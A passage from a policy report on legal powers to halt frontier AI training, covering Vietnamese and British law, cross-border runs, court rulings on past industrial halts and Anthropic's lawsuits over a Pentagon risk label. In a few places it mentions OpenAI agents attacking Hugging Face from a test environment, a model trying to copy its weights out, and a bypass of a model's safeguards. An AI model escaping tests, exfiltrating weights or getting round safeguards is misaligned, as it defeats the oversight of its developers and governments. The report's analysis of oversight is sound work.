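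### Vietnam

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibility more fully than any other national law in Perez's survey. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Users must also report the incident. State agencies can require a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first.

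The trigger, a "serious incident", is also broad. In the translation from the government's news service, Báo Chính phủ, it is an event during a system's operation that causes, or creates a risk of, significant harm to life, health, property, cybersecurity, public order and several other interests. An agent that broke out of a test environment would probably qualify even if it had not hurt anyone. However, "public order" can be read broadly, and an official could use it against a chatbot that criticized the government.

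The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers research and development as well as use. But Article 12 allows a stop only after an incident during operation, so it would be hard to apply to a training run that was only heading towards a dangerous capability. A separate, temporary power covers systems that were already running in March 2026. Until March 2027, or September 2027 in health, education and finance, the authorities can have these systems suspended or shut down if they determine that the systems pose a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) warns that much of the law is vague and awaits clarification from the government.

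The question about training has little practical importance in Vietnam, which has no frontier developer. The law applies to foreign organizations that take part in AI activities there, so in practice its use against a frontier model would be to end the model's service in Vietnam.

### The United Kingdom

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would probably allow ministers to stop a training run. Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of energy supplies or communications. The government can act before the emergency begins if it is about to occur. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and requisition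 or destroy property, so they could close a data centre or forbid one kind of work inside it.

Ministers must believe that the need is urgent and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The measures must also be proportionate. Regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers put them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then, though ministers can make new ones. Any offence they create can carry at most three months in prison. A judge can quash the regulations, as with other secondary legislation. The hardest condition to meet would be that there is an emergency. A model that was attacking the power grid would clearly qualify, but worrying test results from an unfinished model might not. Governments have been very reluctant to use the Act, and ministers relied on other laws even during the Covid pandemic.

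The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is easier to use but applies only when someone gains control of a company or an asset, which can include software and technical knowledge. A minister can review such a deal and block it, unwind it or attach conditions. In July 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and it could treat a sale of model weights similarly. The Act does not cover deals completed before November 2020, so ministers could not use Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the London laboratory, to impose conditions on DeepMind's training today.

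Some members of Parliament want a power designed specifically to stop AI systems, and they have tried to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential computer systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause on "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems they use or deploy, in an AI emergency. The aim, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, was to let the government intervene against a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Perez found no AI instrument in force anywhere that covers the servers, chips or power supply, so this power would have been new. It would also have covered training, since shutting down a data centre stops any training there.

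Even so, the amendment, as published in the campaign group ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would only have allowed ministers to create the power through regulations. It said that regulations "may confer" the power, but did not require ministers to write them. The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause, and in September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers there, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported.

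The government proposed a milder measure on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and punish those that refused. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had about a day to examine it. Inspection and testing would not themselves halt development, but they might give ministers the evidence they would need for a halt.

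Clause 43 of the bill may come closer. It would let a minister give directions to regulated organizations on national security grounds, and data centres above a certain size would be regulated as essential services. The government's examples include isolating a risky system from the network. Isolation could contain a model that was attacking other systems, and could interrupt a training run that depended on several sites. An order to shut the whole centre because of what a customer was training there would stretch a power designed for cyber defence. Some directions would be secret. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026) records that the minister had assured the opposition that Parliament would have some way to scrutinize even redacted directions.

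### When a company trains in several countries

Suppose an American company is training a model on 100,000 chips, with half in Texas and a quarter each in Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The run has 30 days left when British ministers close the British site. If the sites exchange results constantly, the whole run may stop for a while. The company then loads its last saved version and continues on the other 75,000 chips. Assuming that the work divides evenly, the rest of the run takes 40 days instead of 30, so the British closure delays it by ten days.

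An order from Washington would do more, because it could be addressed to the company and its executives instead of a single site. They would have to halt work at all three sites or face penalties at home. Britain could try the same approach with a developer that had managers or important researchers in London. A government's power over a developer depends on which of its staff, assets and customers are within reach, as well as on where the machines are.

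Courts have disagreed about orders that reach abroad. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within months, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice declined to make Google apply removals required by European privacy law worldwide. A developer ordered to stop training everywhere could similarly ask a court in another country to protect its work there, and the host government might support the developer if that government had paid for the data centre.

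Copies make the problem worse, because if the company has already sent the weights to Abu Dhabi, a partner there might carry on without it. Governments would have to act together or persuade the companies to do so. Perez recalls the effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. That effort brought together antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers from many countries, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

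## How have courts treated halts ordered in other industries?

No American judge has yet ruled on an order to stop an AI training run, but judges have ruled on orders that closed mines, idled drilling rigs, kept cruise ships out of service and interrupted wind farm construction. Their rulings give some idea of what a judge would want to know about an AI halt and how much a company gains by winning.

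### Gold mines, 1942

By early 1941, officials preparing the United States for war saw that the country was running short of copper and similar metals, and of the machinery to mine them. They first gave gold mines the lowest priority for new equipment. On 8 October 1942, the War Production Board ordered "nonessential" gold mines to close. Operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except upkeep. Small mines were exempt, and owners facing exceptional hardship could appeal to the board. The board relied on a wartime law for allocating scarce materials, a forerunner of the allocation power in the Defense Production Act.

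Saving equipment was a fairly weak reason for the order, since a November 1941 report to the mobilization authorities had estimated that gold mining used at most $7 million of equipment a year. Officials mainly hoped that the miners would move to copper mines, but few did. The board revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

The first owner did not sue until 1950, when money was the only remedy left. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the owners argued that the government had taken their right to mine. The U.S. Court of Claims dismissed the first case. In 1956, on fuller evidence, it ruled for six companies in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, with Judge Littleton writing the opinion.

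The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote that the government had never occupied or used the mines, that it had made a reasoned decision to suspend a wasteful use of scarce equipment and labour, and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful wartime regulation. The government had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if it lost. Justice Harlan dissented, pointing out that this was the only order of the war that expressly shut down a lawful and productive industry, and that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines by closing them.

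### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began an oil spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar, whose department leases the seabed to oil companies, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 that companies were already drilling.

Salazar could rely on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which provides for suspending operations on a federal lease if they threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. Even so, companies that served the rigs sued on 7 June and won a preliminary injunction on 22 June, 25 days after the order.

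In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana called the Deepwater Horizon spill an unprecedented disaster, but he could not see how evidence about one rig justified stopping every rig in more than 500 feet of water. The Interior Department's safety report had discussed depths of over 1,000 feet, and most of the 33 rigs had passed a government inspection since the explosion. The department had not considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules, and it had not estimated how long those rules would take to carry out. Its report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when eight of them had publicly disagreed with it.

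The companies gained very little from winning. On the day of the ruling, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order, and six days later one of his officials repeated this at a meeting with the industry. An oil executive at the meeting took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Salazar replaced the moratorium with another of the same scope, supported by fuller reasons and much more evidence. He lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early, and no court decided whether the second version was lawful.

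Feldman held the department in contempt for getting around his injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. A divided appeals court reversed him. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Judge Southwick (2013) reasoned that Feldman had blocked the first moratorium only because the department had failed to explain it, so the department was free to impose another with a better explanation. Southwick added that this would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had found that the department had no power to impose a moratorium, a question Feldman had not decided.

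### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

Feldman asked in his opinion whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. David Guest, a lawyer for an environmental group, also used an airplane comparison in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, but he argued that if a jetliner crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why.

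The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX when one crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Dozens of countries grounded the plane while the FAA was still reaffirming its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

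The FAA issued the grounding order under a statute that lets it act immediately in an air-safety emergency. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite data, which together suggested that the two crashes might have a shared cause. The grounding would last until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

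Boeing did not fight the order. It still professed full confidence in the plane, but Business Jet Traveler reported that the company had recommended the grounding that day. The order covered only flying, so Boeing could keep building the aircraft. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers for testing, repair or storage. The agency lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the planes needed corrective work before they flew again, and airlines had to complete new pilot training.

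### Cruise ships, 2020 and 2021

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned cruises from US ports on 14 March 2020, about 40 days after a large Covid-19 outbreak on the *Diamond Princess* in Japan. Most of the industry had stopped voluntarily the day before. The CDC extended the ban three times. On 30 October it replaced the ban with a "conditional sailing order", which required each ship to pass through four phases, including a simulated voyage, before it could carry passengers freely again. By April 2021 no company had begun a simulated voyage, partly because the CDC had published almost no instructions for one.

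In *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021), Florida challenged the conditions that the CDC had set for cruise ships to resume sailing. Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida granted a preliminary injunction on 18 June, 71 days after Florida sued and 461 days after the original ban on cruises. He ruled that the CDC probably lacked the authority to impose the conditions. The agency relied on a 1944 quarantine law that allows inspection, fumigation, disinfection, the destruction of infected animals or articles, and "other measures". Merryday read "other measures" as covering only measures similar to those listed. The CDC had never before detained a whole fleet or closed a multi-billion-dollar industry for an extended time. Its lawyer had said at a hearing that its authority extended to reducing the transmission of a disease to zero, and Merryday doubted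 that Congress had meant to grant a power with so few limits.

He also found the order arbitrary. More than half of American adults were vaccinated by then, and he thought the agency was relying on "stale data", The Capitolist reported.

Merryday delayed the injunction until 18 July to give the CDC time to respond. An appeals court blocked it on 17 July by two votes to one, but six days later the same judges reversed their decision and let it take effect (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. Court Reverses Course (Again) On Florida's Suspension of CDC Cruise Restrictions*). In August the Supreme Court read the same passage of the quarantine law narrowly when it ended the CDC's nationwide ban on evictions.

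### Offshore wind farms, 2025 and 2026

On 22 December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on five wind farms off the East Coast for 90 days. It based the suspensions on classified information from the Pentagon and did not point to any accident or attack. Its announcement, *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases*, cited the rapid evolution of adversaries' technology and the projects' closeness to large cities. The administration also argued that turbines could interfere with military radar.

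A regulation expressly allows officials to order 90-day suspensions, and they urged judges not to second-guess classified assessments. All five developers sued. In the first days, one judge refused an emergency request from the Virginia project. But the first injunction came after about three weeks, and every project had one by 2 February 2026, 42 days after the suspensions.

The judges were not persuaded that an undisclosed danger had suddenly overridden years of consultation with the Pentagon. According to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026), they also asked why construction had to stop if the danger came from operating turbines, especially since the government was letting finished turbines run. National Law Review reported that Judge Royce Lamberth noted interviews in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had complained about the cost of wind power and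 its effects on wildlife, which suggested that security was not the real reason for the halt.

Lamberth had already ruled on one of these projects, Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island. The department had halted it in August 2025, also citing national security. A month later he blocked that order too, calling it "the height of arbitrary and capricious actions", according to Spencer Fane's *The Federal Wind Energy Dance*. As in the drilling case, the first injunction did not prevent a second halt.

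### The five halts compared

| Halt | Danger | Legal basis | Trigger to order | Order to first ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mines | Wartime shortage of metals and miners | Law for allocating scarce materials | About 20 months | About 8 years | Owners got no compensation; the board had revoked the order in 1945 |
| Deepwater drilling | Another blowout | Offshore leasing law with a power to suspend | 38 days | 25 days | Judge found the order poorly explained; the department reissued it 20 days later |
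| Boeing 737 MAX | Another crash from a shared fault | Emergency power over air safety | 3 days after the second crash | No ruling | FAA lifted the order after 616 days |
| Cruise ships | Spread of Covid-19 | Quarantine law | About 40 days | 461 days | Judge found too little authority and old evidence; injunction applied in Florida |
| Offshore wind | Classified, including radar interference | Offshore leasing rules with a power to suspend | No public trigger | About 21 days to the first injunction | Judges found no adequate explanation; construction resumed |

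The government's evidence about the specific thing it halted best distinguishes these cases. The FAA had data from two crashed planes of the same type, and it grounded only that type. Salazar had evidence from one failed rig and stopped all the other deepwater rigs. In the wind cases, officials gave the developers no details of the danger. The CDC began with strong evidence of outbreaks on ships, but by June 2021 that evidence was more than a year old.

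Judges blocked the drilling and wind orders even though both rested on express powers to suspend work. A suitable statute still gave Salazar a second chance, since he only had to write better reasons. Better reasons would not have solved the CDC's main problem, because Merryday thought only Congress could give the agency the power it wanted.

An end date did little to protect an order in court. Judges blocked all three orders that had one, while the gold-mine order and the grounding had none. Feldman was not persuaded by a six-month limit because nobody could tell him what the department would accomplish in that time. Merryday counted it against the CDC that its repeated extensions had kept ships idle for 15 months. A time limit probably helps only if it matches the time needed to investigate or repair something.

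Conditions for resuming did not reliably protect the halted companies either. The CDC set out by far the most detailed conditions, but it kept changing them and reserved the right to add more. The FAA began with a single general condition and settled the necessary repairs later. Boeing could work towards those repairs because it knew which system the FAA was examining.

Five well-known cases are a small sample, and another difference between them makes it hard to attribute the outcomes to any of these features. Nobody asked a judge to stop the gold-mine order or the grounding while it was in force. Challengers did make that request in the other three cases, and they won each time.

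### Why the gold-mine order survived

The gold-mine order fits the expected pattern least well. The board used a statute about materials to close an industry, although nothing was wrong with the mines. The order had no end date and no condition for reopening, yet it stayed in force for 996 days, and the government won in the Supreme Court.

The explanation is largely that the owners sued later, for compensation, so the justices did not have to decide whether a judge should have stopped the order in 1942. Two judges on the lower court thought a judge could have stopped it. Chief Judge Jones wrote in his dissent in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* that the president had no power to close the mines directly, and that a court could probably have blocked that part of the order. But he thought a lawsuit was impractical in wartime because the company would have appeared to be hindering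 the war effort.

Jones also thought an injunction would have been useless, because separate paragraphs of the order forbade the mines to use materials and equipment. He considered those paragraphs valid, and they would have closed the mines without an explicit command to close. Officials using the Defense Production Act might do the same by forbidding the use of certain chips for large training runs instead of ordering a company to stop training. A judge today might well recognize this as an order to stop, as Harlan did in 1958, but the approach would at least keep the order close to the wording of the statute.

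### What an AI halt would share with these cases

A halt on AI training would most resemble the wind orders. The government would probably cite national security and keep its evidence secret, and it would be interrupting a very expensive project partway through. A judge could also ask why training must stop if a model becomes dangerous only when people use it. A similar question hurt the government in the wind cases. Officials would need evidence of a danger during training, such as an unfinished model trying to copy its weights to outside computers, or security so weak that spies could steal them.

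The wind developers held federal approvals that had taken years to get, so the government had to explain why it had changed its position. An AI developer would lack that advantage, because training a model requires no federal permit. A developer whose earlier model had gone through the voluntary government review might try a similar argument, but it would be weaker. If officials used export controls, as they did against Anthropic, the developer could not argue that the halt was arbitrary, as the wind developers successfully did, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from review on that ground.

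The drilling case is a warning against stopping a whole industry after one company's accident. If the government had responded to the attack on Hugging Face by ordering every frontier developer to stop training for six months, the evidence would have concerned OpenAI's agents in OpenAI's test environment, and Anthropic or Google could have asked what it proved about theirs. An order to OpenAI alone, lasting until it had secured that environment, would have been much easier to defend. Even then, the government would not have had the legal position that Salazar had. The government owns the seabed and leases it on terms that allow suspension, whereas AI companies train models on private property. Feldman also counted it as a harm that rigs would probably leave for other parts of the world, and AI developers would threaten to move their training abroad.

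In one respect, a fault in an AI model would justify a broader halt than a fault in an aircraft, because every copy of a model has the same weights and a serious flaw in one is probably in all of them. This would support withdrawing the model from use, as the FAA did with the MAX, but it would be a weaker reason to stop work on the next model, which may behave differently. The FAA had an emergency statute, a certification system and accident investigators with access to the wreckage. An AI agency would have none of these unless Congress provided them. It also could not count on the developer's support, although a company may accept a halt to reassure its customers, as Boeing did.

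In the cruise orders, officials stretched an old law to cover an entire industry, and their evidence became outdated as the halt went on. Evidence about AI would become outdated faster. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier to block the reported bypass of Fable 5, so a halt based on that bypass could have lost its justification within a month. The CDC could also point to people who had already caught the disease on ships, while an AI agency might have only test results and forecasts.

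Florida's lawsuit also shows that a halt might be challenged in court even if the developer doesn't sue. The state could sue because the shutdown had cost it money. It had paid about $20 million in unemployment benefits to former cruise workers, compared with less than $500,000 in a typical year, and it expected to lose about $82 million a year in sales tax. Texas might make a similar claim if an order idled a large data centre there, even if the company using it preferred to stay on good terms with the federal government.

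*Central Eureka* would help the government most if a developer demanded compensation. The developer would keep its data centre and saved weights and could resume training after the halt, much as the mine owners kept their mines. An order to delete the weights would be harder to defend on that basis. The comparison would also be weaker outside wartime, or if the government left the chips idle instead of putting them to a more urgent use.

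Perez examined forty AI instruments and found none in which lawmakers or companies had fully worked out when a stopped system may start again. Officials who order a halt to training could name the test a model must pass or the security measure the company must install. The developer would then know what it had to do, and a judge could check whether it had done it. The officials would also have to leave those requirements unchanged long enough for the company to meet them, which the CDC did not manage to do with the cruise lines.

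## On what grounds could a developer challenge a halt in a US court?

No frontier developer has yet asked a US court to lift an order to stop training. The closest case concerns the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which did not stop the company from training or selling models. The label is the only national-security measure that a frontier developer has fought in court, and Anthropic used most of the arguments that a developer could raise against a halt. Two courts ruled opposite ways on its challenge.

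### Anthropic's two lawsuits

On 27 February, the day after Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk under both section 3252 of title 10, which covers defense systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers information technology across the government. Congress required challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in both California and Washington. It filed both suits on 9 March.

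It made much the same claims in both courts. It argued that officials were punishing it for its public statements, that they had given it no chance to respond, that neither law covered a disagreement over contract terms, and that their reasons were arbitrary. In California it also argued that Trump had no power to issue his order.

The California court suspended all the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on every claim except the one about Trump's power (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also dismissed claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The main risk it cited was that Anthropic might disable or alter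 Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access its models once the Pentagon has installed them, and the government stopped relying on that argument.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, although it accepted that Anthropic's financial harm was irreparable, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute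 over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. Lin had given little weight to the same history. One incident involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The two laws also define the risk differently. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully control, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with hostile actors who use deception. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for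 a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed elsewhere. Thayer (2026) defended the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case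 because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the broader measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

In one respect, a halt order would be easier for a developer to challenge than the label. The government has considerable freedom in choosing its suppliers, but much less in telling a private company what to do with its own computers. Lin relied on this distinction when she found that the broader measures went well beyond a customer's decision to stop buying.

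The grounds for challenging a halt also differ in what a developer would gain by winning.

| Challenge | Leading cases | What a win would bring |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | *Youngstown* (1952), *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | The halt ends, and officials need a different law |
| Poor reasons or skipped steps | *State Farm* (1983) | The halt usually ends, but officials may issue it again |
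| Free speech | *New York Times* (1971), *TikTok* (2025) | The halt ends, and Congress may be unable to restore it |
| No fair hearing | *Mathews* (1976) | A hearing, sometimes while the halt continues |
| Taking of property | *Penn Central* (1978), *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) | Money, usually years later |
| State overreach | *National Pork Producers* (2023) | The state's halt ends, but a federal one remains possible |

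### Did the officials have the power?

A court would probably first decide whether the government had legal authority to order the halt, because if it didn't, the court would not need to consider whether the halt was wise or fair. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute allowed this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure. Courts now mostly follow Justice Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when he has Congress's permission, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

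If a president ordered a developer to stop training and cited no statute, the developer would have a very good case under *Youngstown*. The government could reply that Congress has not rejected such a power, since a bill that never came to a vote proves little about what Congress wants. It could also invoke the president's own constitutional duty to defend the country. This second argument might persuade a judge if the model were attacking military networks, but probably not if it had only done badly on a safety test.

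Anthropic nevertheless lost its *Youngstown* claim. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority when he told agencies what to stop using. Citing an earlier Supreme Court case, she added that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute. But Anthropic won against most of the agencies under section 558(b) of title 5, which forbids agencies to issue orders or impose sanctions without legal authority. A developer facing a halt would therefore do well to sue the department that carries out the order, as the steel companies did when they sued Sawyer.

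In practice, officials would cite some statute, and the dispute would be over how far it goes. The developer's best argument is the major questions doctrine. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the CDC had relied on the same quarantine law as in the cruise cases to ban evictions nationwide during the pandemic. The Supreme Court found that a law about fumigation and pest control did not support a measure covering at least 80 percent of the country, and said it expected Congress to speak clearly when granting powers of such significance.

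A developer would argue that none of the older statutes mentions AI, and that no president has used one to stop a company from making software. The government could answer that a thirty-day order to one company is much narrower than a nationwide ban, and that the major questions doctrine matters less in national security, as Justice Kavanaugh suggested in a 2025 opinion. Three justices, short of a majority, did apply the doctrine to tariffs in *Learning Resources*, even though tariffs affect foreign relations. An industry-wide halt under an old statute would be highly vulnerable to this challenge. A short order about one data centre, under the Defense Production Act's power to allocate facilities, would have a reasonable chance of surviving it.

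The third question about authority is whose reading of the statute counts. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claimed that "facilities" included a training cluster, a judge would no longer have to defer to that reading.

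The decision may be of limited help to developers. The justices also recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and that courts then only check whether the agency stayed within its limits. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate facilities to the extent he thinks "necessary or appropriate", which looks very much like a grant of discretion. Judges who interpret a statute for themselves may also read the government's power broadly. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit interpreted "manipulate" independently and still agreed with the Pentagon.

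### Did they have good reasons, and follow the rules?

If the statute does allow a halt, the developer can still challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 federal officials cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. They thought many drivers would detach the belts, but they never considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives reasons that contradict its evidence.

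Officials who stopped a training run would therefore have to explain why a milder step, such as requiring better security for the weights, would not have been enough. If the danger was the model's ability to write cyberweapons, the developer might offer to suspend only the training that improved that ability.

The Anthropic case shows how officials can lose on this ground. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth stated that there was none, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that anyone had looked. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael's office produced the reasons for the designation one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered it. The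 day after the designation became final, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that national security was a pretext.

The government argues that courts should defer to its predictions about danger, which it often has to make quickly and with incomplete information. This argument succeeded in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. The government can also show a judge classified evidence in private. A developer would have a stronger case if it could show, as Anthropic did in California, that officials had misunderstood a basic fact about the technology.

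The grounds for a challenge also depend on which official signs the order. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, so a president who personally signed an order under the Defense Production Act could try to avoid the *State Farm* test. The developer could still argue that the test applied to the department enforcing the order. Export controls are exempt from the test regardless of who signs them.

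Procedure would probably be a minor issue for an order to one developer. The duty to publish a proposal and invite comments applies to general rules, so officials could skip it. They would still have to follow any steps the statute itself requires, which Hegseth failed to do. But a judge may find a mistake and still leave the decision in force while the agency corrects it. The D.C. Circuit did this in August 2026, in a case Lin cites repeatedly. It found that the Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, a Chinese military company without a fair process, but it left the label in force. A developer could similarly win its case and remain shut down. Even if the judge cancelled the order, officials could issue another with better reasons, as the Interior Department did after *Hornbeck*.

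### Is training a model a form of speech?

A First Amendment challenge is more ambitious, because winning it might defeat even a halt that Congress had expressly authorized. Mark and Scher think the algorithms that people write for training are probably speech, but the model's weights probably are not. They think the model's outputs are probably protected as the speech of the people who use it, though not as the model's own.

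Developers' main precedent for arguing that code is speech is *Bernstein*. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel emphasized that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and it did not hold that all software is speech.

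Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine can readily use. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but this overstates the ruling, since the panel gave no opinion on object code. The panel's decision also helps developers less than it appears to, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The comparison is still sensible, because nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what an engineer thinks.

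A developer could argue instead that training is an editorial process. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's decisions about which posts to show as expression. The D.C. Circuit has noted that Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of principles and values, and the company's lawyers could say that a halt prevents it from expressing them. Developers could also compare computing power to ink and paper, because a government that cuts off a newspaper's paper supply is interfering with its speech.

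The government would answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that the halt regulated conduct rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. Officials could rely on that case if they halted a training run because the model's weights were poorly secured. Their argument would be weaker if they objected to what the finished model might tell people, such as how to make a pathogen, because a judge might see the halt as a restriction on information.

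Courts routinely distinguish what code communicates from what it does. Mark and Scher cite a series of rulings since *Bernstein* that upheld restrictions on software, including programs that break copy protection, because the government was concerned with what the software did. In such cases judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to substantially serve an important public interest. Preventing a catastrophe is such an interest, so a halt to training would probably survive if the evidence of danger was real.

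### Classified research and licensed models

A ban on publishing research is much harder to defend. Mark and Scher say that a law letting officials classify a new training method and forbid its inventors to describe it would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That test comes from Justice Stewart's opinion in *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Only one other justice joined the opinion, so the test is not strictly the court's rule, but later courts have treated it as a guide. A judge found the test met in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case.

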